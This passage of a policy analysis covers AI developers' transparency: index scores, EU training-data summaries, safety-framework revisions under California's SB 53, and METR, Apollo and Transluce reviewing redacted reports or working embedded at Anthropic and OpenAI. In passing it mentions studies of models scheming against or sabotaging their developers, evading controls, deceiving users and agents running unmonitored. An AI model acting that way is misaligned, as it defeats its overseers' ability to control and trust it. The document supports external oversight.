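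IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored in between, averaging 36.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' own reports, including newly released facts |
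| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Companies' own reports for seven, researchers' searches for six |

The fall from 58 to 41 overstates the decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators for that edition and made several of them stricter. They also added companies that had never taken part, and for some companies they had to search for information that others had supplied themselves. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions the changed criteria before reporting that Meta dropped from 60 to 31.

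Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs published figures for its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but not in 2025. The rankings are also informative, because all the companies in an edition face the same criteria. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second to last in 2025.

Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models, and how the models affect the economy. They published many test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't tell how much the overlap inflated the scores.

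An index of disclosure can't show whether the disclosures are true, because the researchers give credit for what a company says about itself and have no access to its records. They also don't score the conduct a company describes, so a developer that admitted to paying its data workers badly could earn the same point as one that paid them well. Every indicator counts equally, whether it concerns water use or the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The score also partly measures effort, since companies that wrote their own reports did considerably better. The index is therefore good for finding subjects that hardly any company discusses, but not for picking the safest developer.

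### Missing documents

A company can fail a publication duty by publishing nothing, something too vague to use, or something untrue. Researchers have found a lot of evidence of the first two failures, but they can rarely test whether published information is true.

The summaries of training content required by the EU were slow to appear. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) reported that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major models without any meaningful summary, four months after the duty began. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a leading developer (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). By 7 August the same Dublin group had found 39 and thought 20 more were missing. At the start of December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries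 and 46 models without one.

The count of 46 is preliminary, because a summary may exist where the researchers haven't looked, or a model may be a close variant of one that another summary covers. For example, the lab lists GPT-5.6 Sol as missing a summary, but OpenAI might argue that its summary for GPT-5.6 Luna is enough. Existing summaries can also be hard to find. OpenAI put its own on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation, and the researchers found several others almost by accident. A novelist who searched for a few hours might reasonably conclude that the summaries didn't exist.

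The same count would be hard to make for California's AB 2013, because each developer posts its statement on its own website in whatever form it chooses.

xAI is the company whose compliance with SB 53 is most in doubt. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks and found no explanation for any of xAI's four revisions. The latest, between December 2025 and June 2026, made 44 material changes, of which 24 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. SB 53's duty to justify material changes was in force by then. Unless xAI published a justification that Zhu missed, or relies on a different document to comply with the Act, it seems to have broken this rule.

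### Vague documents

Blankvoort and colleagues grade each EU summary for transparency and usefulness, using 242 metrics. The lab had graded 64 summaries by the start of December. All six of OpenAI's got a C+ for transparency, Anthropic's got a C or C+, and both companies' summaries got a D+ for usefulness. The graders want more disclosure and may be strict, but anyone can check the omissions they describe. For example, Anthropic gave the date up to which it had collected "some data". Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it used one.

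Pleias, a small French developer, got an A+ in both categories for one summary, and the Swiss model Apertus got an A and an A+. A company can evidently fill in the template well. But both developers deliberately train on open data, so they had few secrets to protect and little reason to fear a copyright suit. Their grades don't prove that OpenAI could be equally open without giving away secrets or risking lawsuits.

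Safety frameworks can be vague about what has changed, even when the text itself is clear. Zhu traced 12 framework revisions by seven developers. Eight of the revisions, containing 392 material changes, came with some published account from the developer of what it had changed. These accounts failed to identify 64% of the changes on a strict reading, and 30% on a lenient reading that gives credit for mentioning the general kind of commitment that changed.

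Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. On the strict reading, companies failed to identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that accelerates research, which it illustrated with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate. It dropped the figure and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

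These percentages are less reliable than they look. AI models did the first round of coding and most of the checks, Zhu settled the disagreements, and no other person coded the changes independently. Counting by document section instead of by commitment lowers the strict figure to 49%. Zhu also stresses that silence doesn't prove an intention to hide anything, since the people writing these accounts may simply prefer to describe what is new.

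The share of unidentified changes was 60% in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to conclude that the law made no difference. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework that follows the statute's wording, so its better-known policy may not be the best place to see the law's effects. Still, Zhu's diagnosis is convincing, because a company can satisfy SB 53 with a long justification that never lists the changes. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies for most revisions of its policy, but it didn't publish one for the largest revision.

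### False documents

None of these studies establishes that a developer published a false statement, and none was in a good position to do so. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. The Dublin researchers found that Anthropic's summaries named no scraped websites, so Reddit's allegation did not contradict anything in them. It is hard to show that a vague document is false. The errors on American vitamin labels were presumably not apparent either until officials tested the food.

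A dispute over SB 53 in February 2026 came closer to testing whether a company had kept its commitments. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by skipping safeguards that its framework required at that level. According to *Fortune*, OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was confident that it had complied.

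### Does thin disclosure change conduct?

Defenders of publication can point to that dispute. The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published a specific rule, and such a rule is enforceable under SB 53. Critics, journalists and prosecutors can compare even a short document with what the company does later. This argument works well for frameworks that contain definite promises, but not for wording such as "may include", which is consistent with almost any conduct. A company can also escape an awkward promise by rewriting it, which is a good reason to adopt Zhu's proposal.

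Publication duties have changed what companies publish. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, in Tech Policy Press, reported no EU summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. All three have since published some. In August the Dublin researchers found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had also published summaries. The Commission could impose fines from August, so fear of a fine probably mattered more than pressure from readers. Meta added 57 commitments to its safety framework in 2026, after SB 53 took effect, though nobody has shown that the law was the reason.

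It is much harder to find a developer that trained or tested a model differently because it had to publish something. Disclosure rules can change what companies do in other industries, and a good example is the nutrition labels that Shen and colleagues criticise. From 2006, American labels had to state how much trans fat a food contained, and many manufacturers changed their recipes. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that trans fat in the blood of white American adults fell by 58% between 2000 and 2009. Local bans and bad publicity caused some of this fall. The label also had advantages that an AI summary lacks, since it gave shoppers one number about one harm and they could choose a different product.

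Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that summaries can produce accountability while the practices and reasons behind a dataset stay hidden. The European Commission, which can already demand records of these, could test this by choosing thirty published summaries at random, comparing each with the developer's files, and announcing how many were false or left out something important. It wouldn't have to reveal any company's sources. If nearly all the summaries were accurate, the remedy would be to require more detail, but if many were false, longer summaries would be of little use until somebody checked them.

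A second test could measure whether the summaries are useful. Researchers could use developers' records to recruit a few hundred authors, half of whom had a book in the training data, and ask each to work out from the published summaries whether their book was used. With the current summaries, they would probably do little better than guess. The Commission could also check the records to see whether developers changed their conduct once they had to describe their data in public, for example by buying more licences or dropping doubtful sources.

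## Who checks that a claim of secrecy is justified

Every mechanism described so far lets a developer withhold something from someone, so its value depends partly on who can test the developer's reasons and what standard they apply. The European Commission could compare a published summary with a developer's files because it can demand both, but most people who doubt a secrecy claim have only the public version.

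### Why a company may claim too much

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, apply an idea from economics to secrecy claims. A principal, such as a shareholder, relies on an agent, such as a manager, who knows more about the work and has their own interests. Cofone and Strandburg argue that an organisation whose algorithm decides who gets a loan, a job or bail is partly an agent of the public. In their view, this includes private companies, because anti-discrimination laws, for example, require them to serve public aims when they make these decisions.

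An organisation's interests can differ from the public's both when it designs a system and when someone asks how the system works. A lender may choose a cheap, inaccurate measure of creditworthiness because most of the harm falls on the people it wrongly refuses. Explaining the system would expose the lender to lawsuits and bad publicity, while most of the benefits would go to others. Even a company with honest managers will therefore tend to disclose too little. A company hiding poor work will give the same reasons for secrecy as one protecting a real secret.

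One common reason for secrecy is that people would game a system if they knew its rules, making themselves look more deserving than they are. Cofone and Strandburg think this is a serious danger only when four conditions hold: the system relies on a loose proxy for what it is meant to measure, the disclosed information concerns something people can change, changing it is easy enough to be worthwhile, and the change doesn't make them more deserving. An applicant who takes a software course because an employer's model rewards it isn't gaming the system, because the course makes them a better candidate.

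The other common reason is trade secrecy, which encourages innovation by stopping rivals from copying work they didn't pay for. This justification is weak for a public body that builds its own system and has no rivals, and for a supplier whose contract already pays for developing a custom product.

New York City cited both the risk of gaming and trade secrecy as reasons for not telling parents how its school admissions lottery worked. Parents can't change a random number, but knowing it might affect which schools they list, so the gaming argument isn't absurd. The trade secrecy argument is harder to understand in a public school system.

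Cofone and Strandburg support their claim that secrecy is excessive mainly with legal scholarship and individual cases like this one, which can't show how common the practice is. xAI's lawsuit over training data is a fair example of an excessive claim by an AI developer, because the judge found that the company had described its alleged secrets too vaguely for them to be protected.

### A test based on mistakes

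Cofone and Strandburg would begin with a system's error profile, which is safe to publish. A system that makes yes-or-no decisions about people can refuse someone who deserved a yes (a false negative) or accept someone who didn't (a false positive). The error profile gives the rate of each mistake, overall and for each social group. It doesn't show a rival how to copy the system or an applicant how to fool it.

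A trade secret claim is most plausible when a system makes few mistakes about any group, because its designers probably did their work properly and good systems tend to be expensive. If a system makes many mistakes about everyone, it contains little that rivals would want to copy. In the difficult cases between these two, Cofone and Strandburg look for large differences between groups and for an unexplained excess of one kind of mistake. They think these should create a rebuttable presumption in favour of disclosure, so the company must disclose more unless it can show a good reason not to.

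Suppose that an employer uses an AI model to choose whom to interview, and that half of the applicants in each of two groups are qualified:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified people it rejects | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Unqualified people it accepts | 50 of 500 (10%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| All mistakes | 100 (10%) | 160 (16%) |

The model is wrong about 13% of applicants overall, which might seem acceptable. But a qualified person in group B is three times as likely to be rejected as one in group A. The test would then work like this:

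1. The employer publishes the table and explains how it estimated the figures. It can't get them from its ordinary records, because it never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. It could have experts carefully review a sample of the rejected applications.
2. The difference between the groups creates the presumption, so the employer has to explain it. It might answer that the model had few past employees from group B to learn from. That may be true, but Cofone and Strandburg don't think the employer alone should decide whether a remedy is worth the money, since the rejected applicants bear the cost of doing nothing.
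3. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the employer has to reveal more, such as who was in the training data and what the model learned to predict.
4. The employer can still object to revealing a particular detail, such as the list of qualities the model rewards. The table gives its fear of gaming some support, because a model that accepts so few unqualified people from group B seems designed to keep them out. But the 150 qualified people it rejected could use the same list to correct the model's mistakes. A sensible compromise would be to publish the make-up of the data and show the list only to an auditor.

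An employer can't avoid the test by never measuring its model's mistakes. Cofone and Strandburg would count a missing error profile against the employer and look instead at how many people the model accepts from each group, which in this example is 500 from group A and 360 from group B.

There can be a problem even when the groups' total error rates are similar. COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending, made mistakes about Black and white defendants at similar rates. But its mistakes about Black defendants were more often wrong predictions that they would reoffend, while white defendants more often benefited from wrong predictions that they wouldn't.

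The test has two weak points. Cofone and Strandburg give no figure for how large a difference has to be, leaving that to judgment in each context. The company also calculates its own error profile, and a company with something to hide has a reason to skew the calculation in its own favor. Cofone and Strandburg would require the company to use the best available methods and publish them, which helps, but an outsider should probably recheck some of the decisions too.

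### Why the test only partly suits catastrophic risks

The employer's model makes thousands of similar decisions, so someone can check them afterwards and calculate an error rate. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics, and no one should wait for one. Comparing groups also doesn't help much when a disaster might harm everyone.

The starting information is also not always safe to publish, since a stage-by-stage table of how often a model helped novices make a weapon would help an attacker. If a regulator wrongly publishes a dangerous method, people may die, which is worse than the advantage a rival may gain when a court wrongly makes the employer reveal its training data.

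Cofone and Strandburg extend their framework to language models and AI agents, using other measures of error where a yes-or-no count doesn't fit. The framework still concerns consequential decisions about people, so it covers a chatbot that screens job applications much better than it covers a chatbot's knowledge of biology.

Parts of the test do carry over. A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions can also wrongly refuse a vaccine researcher or answer someone planning a poisoning. A developer could usually publish the rates of both errors without revealing which questions got through, and a high rate of dangerous answers would be a good reason for an outsider to read the full test. The burden of explanation could also shift to the developer after an incident, or after an outside test contradicted its system card. The developer would then have to disclose further details to a reviewer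 who could keep them secret.

Waiting for a warning sign before checking withheld material is risky, however, when the first clear sign could be a disaster. For catastrophic risks, it makes more sense for someone to read the material routinely, even when nothing looks wrong.

### Three ways to check

| | Developer's own justification | Regulator's weighing | Full-text review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Redactions under California's SB 53 | The European Commission's case files | METR's reviews for Anthropic |
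| Who decides | The developer | The Commission | The developer, but the reviewer comments publicly |
| Standard | The cut is necessary to protect a listed interest | One party's need for a document against the harm to its owner | The reason is accurate, the cut is reasonable, and it doesn't hide anything that changes the conclusion |
| Who else reads the missing text | Nobody, as a rule | Officials, and usually a few outside advisers | The reviewer |

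SB 53 gives nobody a routine right to compare a developer's justification for a redaction with the redacted text. A developer can hold itself to a stricter standard than the Act's by also weighing the public benefit. In its Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that was commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". But a company that applies this standard to itself still has the incentives that Cofone and Strandburg describe, so Anthropic's promise to have reviewers comment on the redactions is at least as important as the wording of the standard.

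### How the European Commission weighs a document

When the European Commission accuses a developer of breaking the AI Act, the Commission's file may contain other companies' secrets. The preamble to the Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 tells officials to consider, for "each individual document", whether the accused company's need for it to defend itself is greater than the harm disclosure might do to whoever supplied it. If the accused company's outside advisers make a good case for showing their client a document, the Commission asks the supplier to agree to a version without the secrets, or to let a few more named people read the original. If the supplier won't agree, the Commission decides on the terms.

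This is a real test of a secrecy claim because someone other than the claimant reads the document and decides. It is also slow, and the Regulation lets the Commission hand over redacted copies instead to avoid disproportionate delay or administrative burden. A small office with a large file may often want to do this.

The Regulation's main limitation is that officials weigh secrecy only against what the accused company needs for its defence. They don't consider whether customers or journalists would benefit from a document, and the Commission generally may not disclose business secrets from the file. An exaggerated claim of secrecy could therefore stand as long as no accused company needs the document.

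### Does the EU make secrecy too easy to claim?

Gauci predicted in July 2025 that companies would answer regulators with redacted documents or refusals, and that officials would have to go to court to see the evidence. Like Cofone and Strandburg, he would make the company prove that disclosure would cause harm. He also wanted regulators to weigh claims case by case and read sensitive material in secure conditions. A company would have 30 days to support its claim. If it gave no adequate justification, the material would automatically go to the regulator in a secure setting.

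The Regulation, adopted a year later, resolves much of this for general-purpose models. When the Commission orders access to a model, it sets a deadline, and the article on access contains no exception for trade secrets. Disputes about secrecy mostly arise later, over who else may see what the Commission holds. The Commission weighs those claims document by document. It can require companies to identify the passages they consider secret and can set time limits, although the Regulation doesn't adopt Gauci's 30-day limit.

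Gauci's presumption in favour of disclosure has also become law for the accused company's outside advisers, who normally see the whole file. The presumption is reversed for the company's own managers, who get further documents only in exceptional cases and only if these are "indispensable" to the defence.

Gauci's criticism still applies to national authorities, because the Regulation covers only the Commission's work on general-purpose models. It does not help a national regulator examining a bank's credit-scoring system. It does not help the public either, although Gauci accepts that publication can do commercial harm that confidential disclosure avoids. He wrote more than a year before the AI Office could enforce these rules, so he had no example of a developer blocking the Office. His argument now seems too pessimistic about what the Commission can see, but nobody has yet tested its powers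 against a company determined to resist.

### What METR read for Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has done something none of these laws requires, which is to read a developer's unredacted safety report and tell the public what it thought of the cuts. Anthropic's sabotage risk reports argue that its models are very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their users or the company. METR judges the redactions by four criteria:

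- what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much;
- whether the stated reasons are right;
- whether the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's;
- whether any of them affects METR's disagreements with the report.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR read the report with and without redactions, as well as an internal critique by Anthropic staff. The redactions, which METR described as relatively small, concerned how Anthropic filters its training data, trains its models and changes them between generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could at least see which arguments were incomplete.

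METR found the cuts justified on balance, but it asked Anthropic to summarize some of the evidence it had removed. That evidence concerned how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. Readers needed some of it to judge whether the report's conclusion held for both models. Anthropic added a summary but kept the details secret. METR considered the redactions of this evidence the only ones that mattered to its assessment.

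METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Opus 4.6, assesses Anthropic's reasons for cutting five passages from the public report. Anthropic cut four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It would have labelled the safety cut "public safety and operational security". It thought Anthropic could publish some of the information in one passage with little downside. Overall, METR concluded that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

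This is some of the best evidence on whether a developer claims more secrecy than it needs, because the reviewer had read the redacted text. It suggests that Anthropic exaggerated slightly and hid nothing important in those passages. But a company that expects an outsider to read its redactions has good reason to make them carefully, so we can infer little about developers that have no reviewer. Anthropic could also have vetoed the Opus 4.6 review, although the only change METR made because of Anthropic was to reword one minor point.

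### What a redaction review leaves out

A company doesn't have to redact information it left out of its report. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report and got many of the answers in private, but METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published those answers.

Some of Anthropic's answers affected METR's assessment. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. A basic human check of the unscanned tasks largely reassured METR. Anthropic also said that one of its published experiments had methodological problems, which made METR slightly more suspicious of the others. Readers know about both because METR mentioned them. METR also dropped an objection after Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with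 safety research, but METR's review doesn't give the explanation, so readers have to trust that it was a good one.

METR published reviews of both the original report and Anthropic's revised version, and recommends reading the review of the original (METR, 2026). Publishing both lets readers see which criticisms Anthropic dealt with. Two significant issues and six minor ones in the first review do not appear in the second.

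A report can also be inadequate without any redactions. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on the danger of AI automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had no specific redactions to assess, but it found that the published evidence didn't support the conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

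Outside review of this kind depends on somebody asking for it. In its risk document for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic repeated its promise about reviewers commenting on redactions. But the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an external review for the August 2026 risk report, though it had the power to, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a review of that report by Anthropic's own model, Mythos 5, which could read internal messages, documents and code. A model can read far more of a company's records than a few visiting researchers, and it may well notice a needless redaction. But Anthropic trains the model and controls what it sees, so the model's approval can't replace an outsider's.

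### A redaction statement for four companies

METR tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts METR could use. METR then wrote one public report about all four companies, which had no right to approve the final text.

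METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a short "redaction summary statement", in which METR says that, apart from any exceptions noted in the report, none of the companies had redacted further information "that was important to our conclusions". The statement works like an auditor's opinion. METR can issue it without qualification to assure readers that the conclusions don't depend on important information they can't see, or qualify it if the conclusions do depend on such information.

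The statement is useful because it covers material that readers don't know exists. Readers can see where an ordinary document has been redacted, but they can't see that a company withheld a fact before METR started writing. Without the statement, they couldn't tell whether the missing facts mattered.

METR is unusually frank about how far the statement can be trusted. It admits that deciding which redactions were important enough to mention was subjective. The companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not qualify the statement or note these cuts elsewhere. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting a redaction. Before approving its information for publication, a company could leave the project without METR telling anyone, so readers can't know whether a fifth company did.

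The statement also covers only what was important to METR's conclusions, and the report was about one danger, that AI agents inside a company might start running without its knowledge or permission. A redacted fact could leave those conclusions unchanged and still matter a great deal to a customer or legislator, for example if it showed that a company monitored its agents less than it had publicly claimed. In its next statement, METR could give the number of redactions, the reasons for them, and how many it had contested, without revealing what the companies removed.

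## Whether outside assessors can be independent on a developer's terms

METR could publish that redaction statement only because four companies had agreed to let it see their models and records. Evaluators with no legal right of access depend on such agreements, and a company can use the same clause in them to protect a secret or hide a bad result. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company as "embedded" assessors. The companies and several assessors have described the terms, so outsiders can compare what each side accepted.

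The terms were worse a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with outside testers, who needed the company's written approval before they published anything. Anything a tester learned from using an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information, and so did the terms of the contract. A tester who had accepted a harmful restriction therefore couldn't tell readers about it without permission. OpenAI approved several reports, including METR's on GPT-5, but readers had no way to know what it would have refused.

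Evaluators also used to see most models only in their final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do damage inside the company long before the public can use it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model, which tests of the model alone can't reveal. Apollo, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in that conclusion because it wants to do this work itself, but its point about procedures still seems right.

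### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), posted on 15 October, says that the company has started to give a team from METR "employee-like access". 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. They also have company computers and desks.

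Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic can't veto what the outside assessors publish. It can require narrow redactions. Anthropic says it can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. METR is supposed to see that material and then give the public its evidence and reasoning.

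Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners who work inside large banks. Both work on site and have access to internal records. But a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't dismiss them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does not clearly meet that standard, since it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. The partnership is surely a small part of Accenture's revenue, but it gives the firm a reason to want Claude to look safe.

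Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. The six METR employees may see a great deal, but if nobody else can repeat what they did, readers have to rely on their judgment.

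### What METR could publish

Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to its opening, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

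The redactions don't sound narrow, although Anthropic told METR that they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That aim is legitimate, and a safety advocate might share it. But the report was about how Anthropic gets faster at building AI, so nearly all the good evidence was also useful to a rival. Even a narrow reason for redacting can remove most of a report on such a subject. METR also describes Anthropic's power in this assessment more broadly than the announcement did, as a right to redact any non-public information.

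METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted. In its earlier review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR had found that the missing passages mattered little, but in this review it told readers that the redactions mattered a lot.

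A reader of the new report is still in a weak position. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together. A trusted reader's summary is nearly as good as the original when the evidence points clearly one way, but other experts, who won't see this evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

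### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with its own subject:

- **Apollo Research** is to send six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives their task as finding out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.
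- **METR** is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards. The two have preliminarily agreed on another assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar faults.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is to help monitor and debug training runs.

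Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Its work will mainly be read by OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the role looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but OpenAI might still want to buy Goodfire, so Goodfire isn't an ideal judge of OpenAI.

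Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI on devices OpenAI provides. They can use a handful of models, including at least one OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' unedited reasoning. They will also see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

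OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is reasonable for people who will read secrets, but a company could also use such a screen to keep out a known critic. OpenAI's protocols for the programme also cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods are useful because an assessor who hopes to work at OpenAI next year has a reason to be lenient.

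### Talking to employees

The rules on conversations are stricter. Under terms that Mowshowitz reproduces, Apollo can't publish anything based on a discussion with an OpenAI employee unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a week in October. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records, if its scope includes them. If it can't find the records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's story. Requiring confirmation is reasonable in that the engineer may be mistaken and OpenAI shouldn't have to answer for gossip. But it also lets OpenAI decide whether an embarrassing remark becomes usable evidence. Apollo can protect itself by reporting a refusal and explaining how it limits the conclusions.

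OpenAI also has a list of employees who may speak to Apollo. If someone who isn't on the list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That works when the assessor already knows whom to ask, but it doesn't help an employee who wants to tell Apollo something awkward without the company knowing. That autumn's dismissals at OpenAI will have made such employees more careful.

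### Reports and redactions

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The word "request" suggests that Transluce could refuse, but refusing is probably not simple, because Transluce lists OpenAI's right as an important restriction and has a procedure for disputes about redactions.

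In a dispute, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee will get the unredacted report, so at least one group outside OpenAI's management will know what was withheld from the public. The Illinois audit law doesn't guarantee the state's attorney general an unredacted report.

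Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that is harder to defend. Its public report will cover only released models, even though Transluce will have examined at least one internal model. If that model deceived its users far more often than the released ones, the committee would hear about it but the public wouldn't. OpenAI can argue that test results would reveal what an unreleased product can do, but a result about deception needn't reveal much about the model's other abilities.

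OpenAI can also request a delay before publication. The principles it issued in September give developers time to fix the problems assessors find before the assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). How reasonable this is depends on the finding. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* distinguishes security vulnerabilities, which malicious actors could exploit and which have a feasible technical fix, from flaws in model behavior, which make up most of what Transluce finds. Transluce tells the developer about the vulnerabilities in advance. Delaying publication of a finding that a model misleads its users would protect the company's reputation more than anyone's safety.

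| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | Six METR staff | Six Apollo staff for four months, a Transluce team for six weeks, and staff from METR and Goodfire |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Selected models, records and employees, depending on the assessment |
| Who publishes | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | The assessors, after OpenAI has seen the report and had a chance to ask for a delay |
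| Redactions | Anthropic can require them. It describes them as narrow | OpenAI can request them for confidential material, though in Apollo's case not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What assessors may say about limits | That Anthropic redacted something, and whether it mattered to the findings | For Apollo and Transluce, the conditions of the work, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |
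| Money | Evaluators shouldn't hold equity or depend on the company | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Lesser terms | SecureBio and Accenture have less access and narrower publishing rights | Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's terms are better on access, which is the hardest thing for a developer to concede. The difference on redactions is smaller than it looks, given what happened to METR's report. OpenAI's assessors have negotiated an unusually clear right to describe what they couldn't do.

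### Apollo's complaint

Within three weeks one of them, Apollo, had used it. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo had signed anyway, presumably because some access was better than none.

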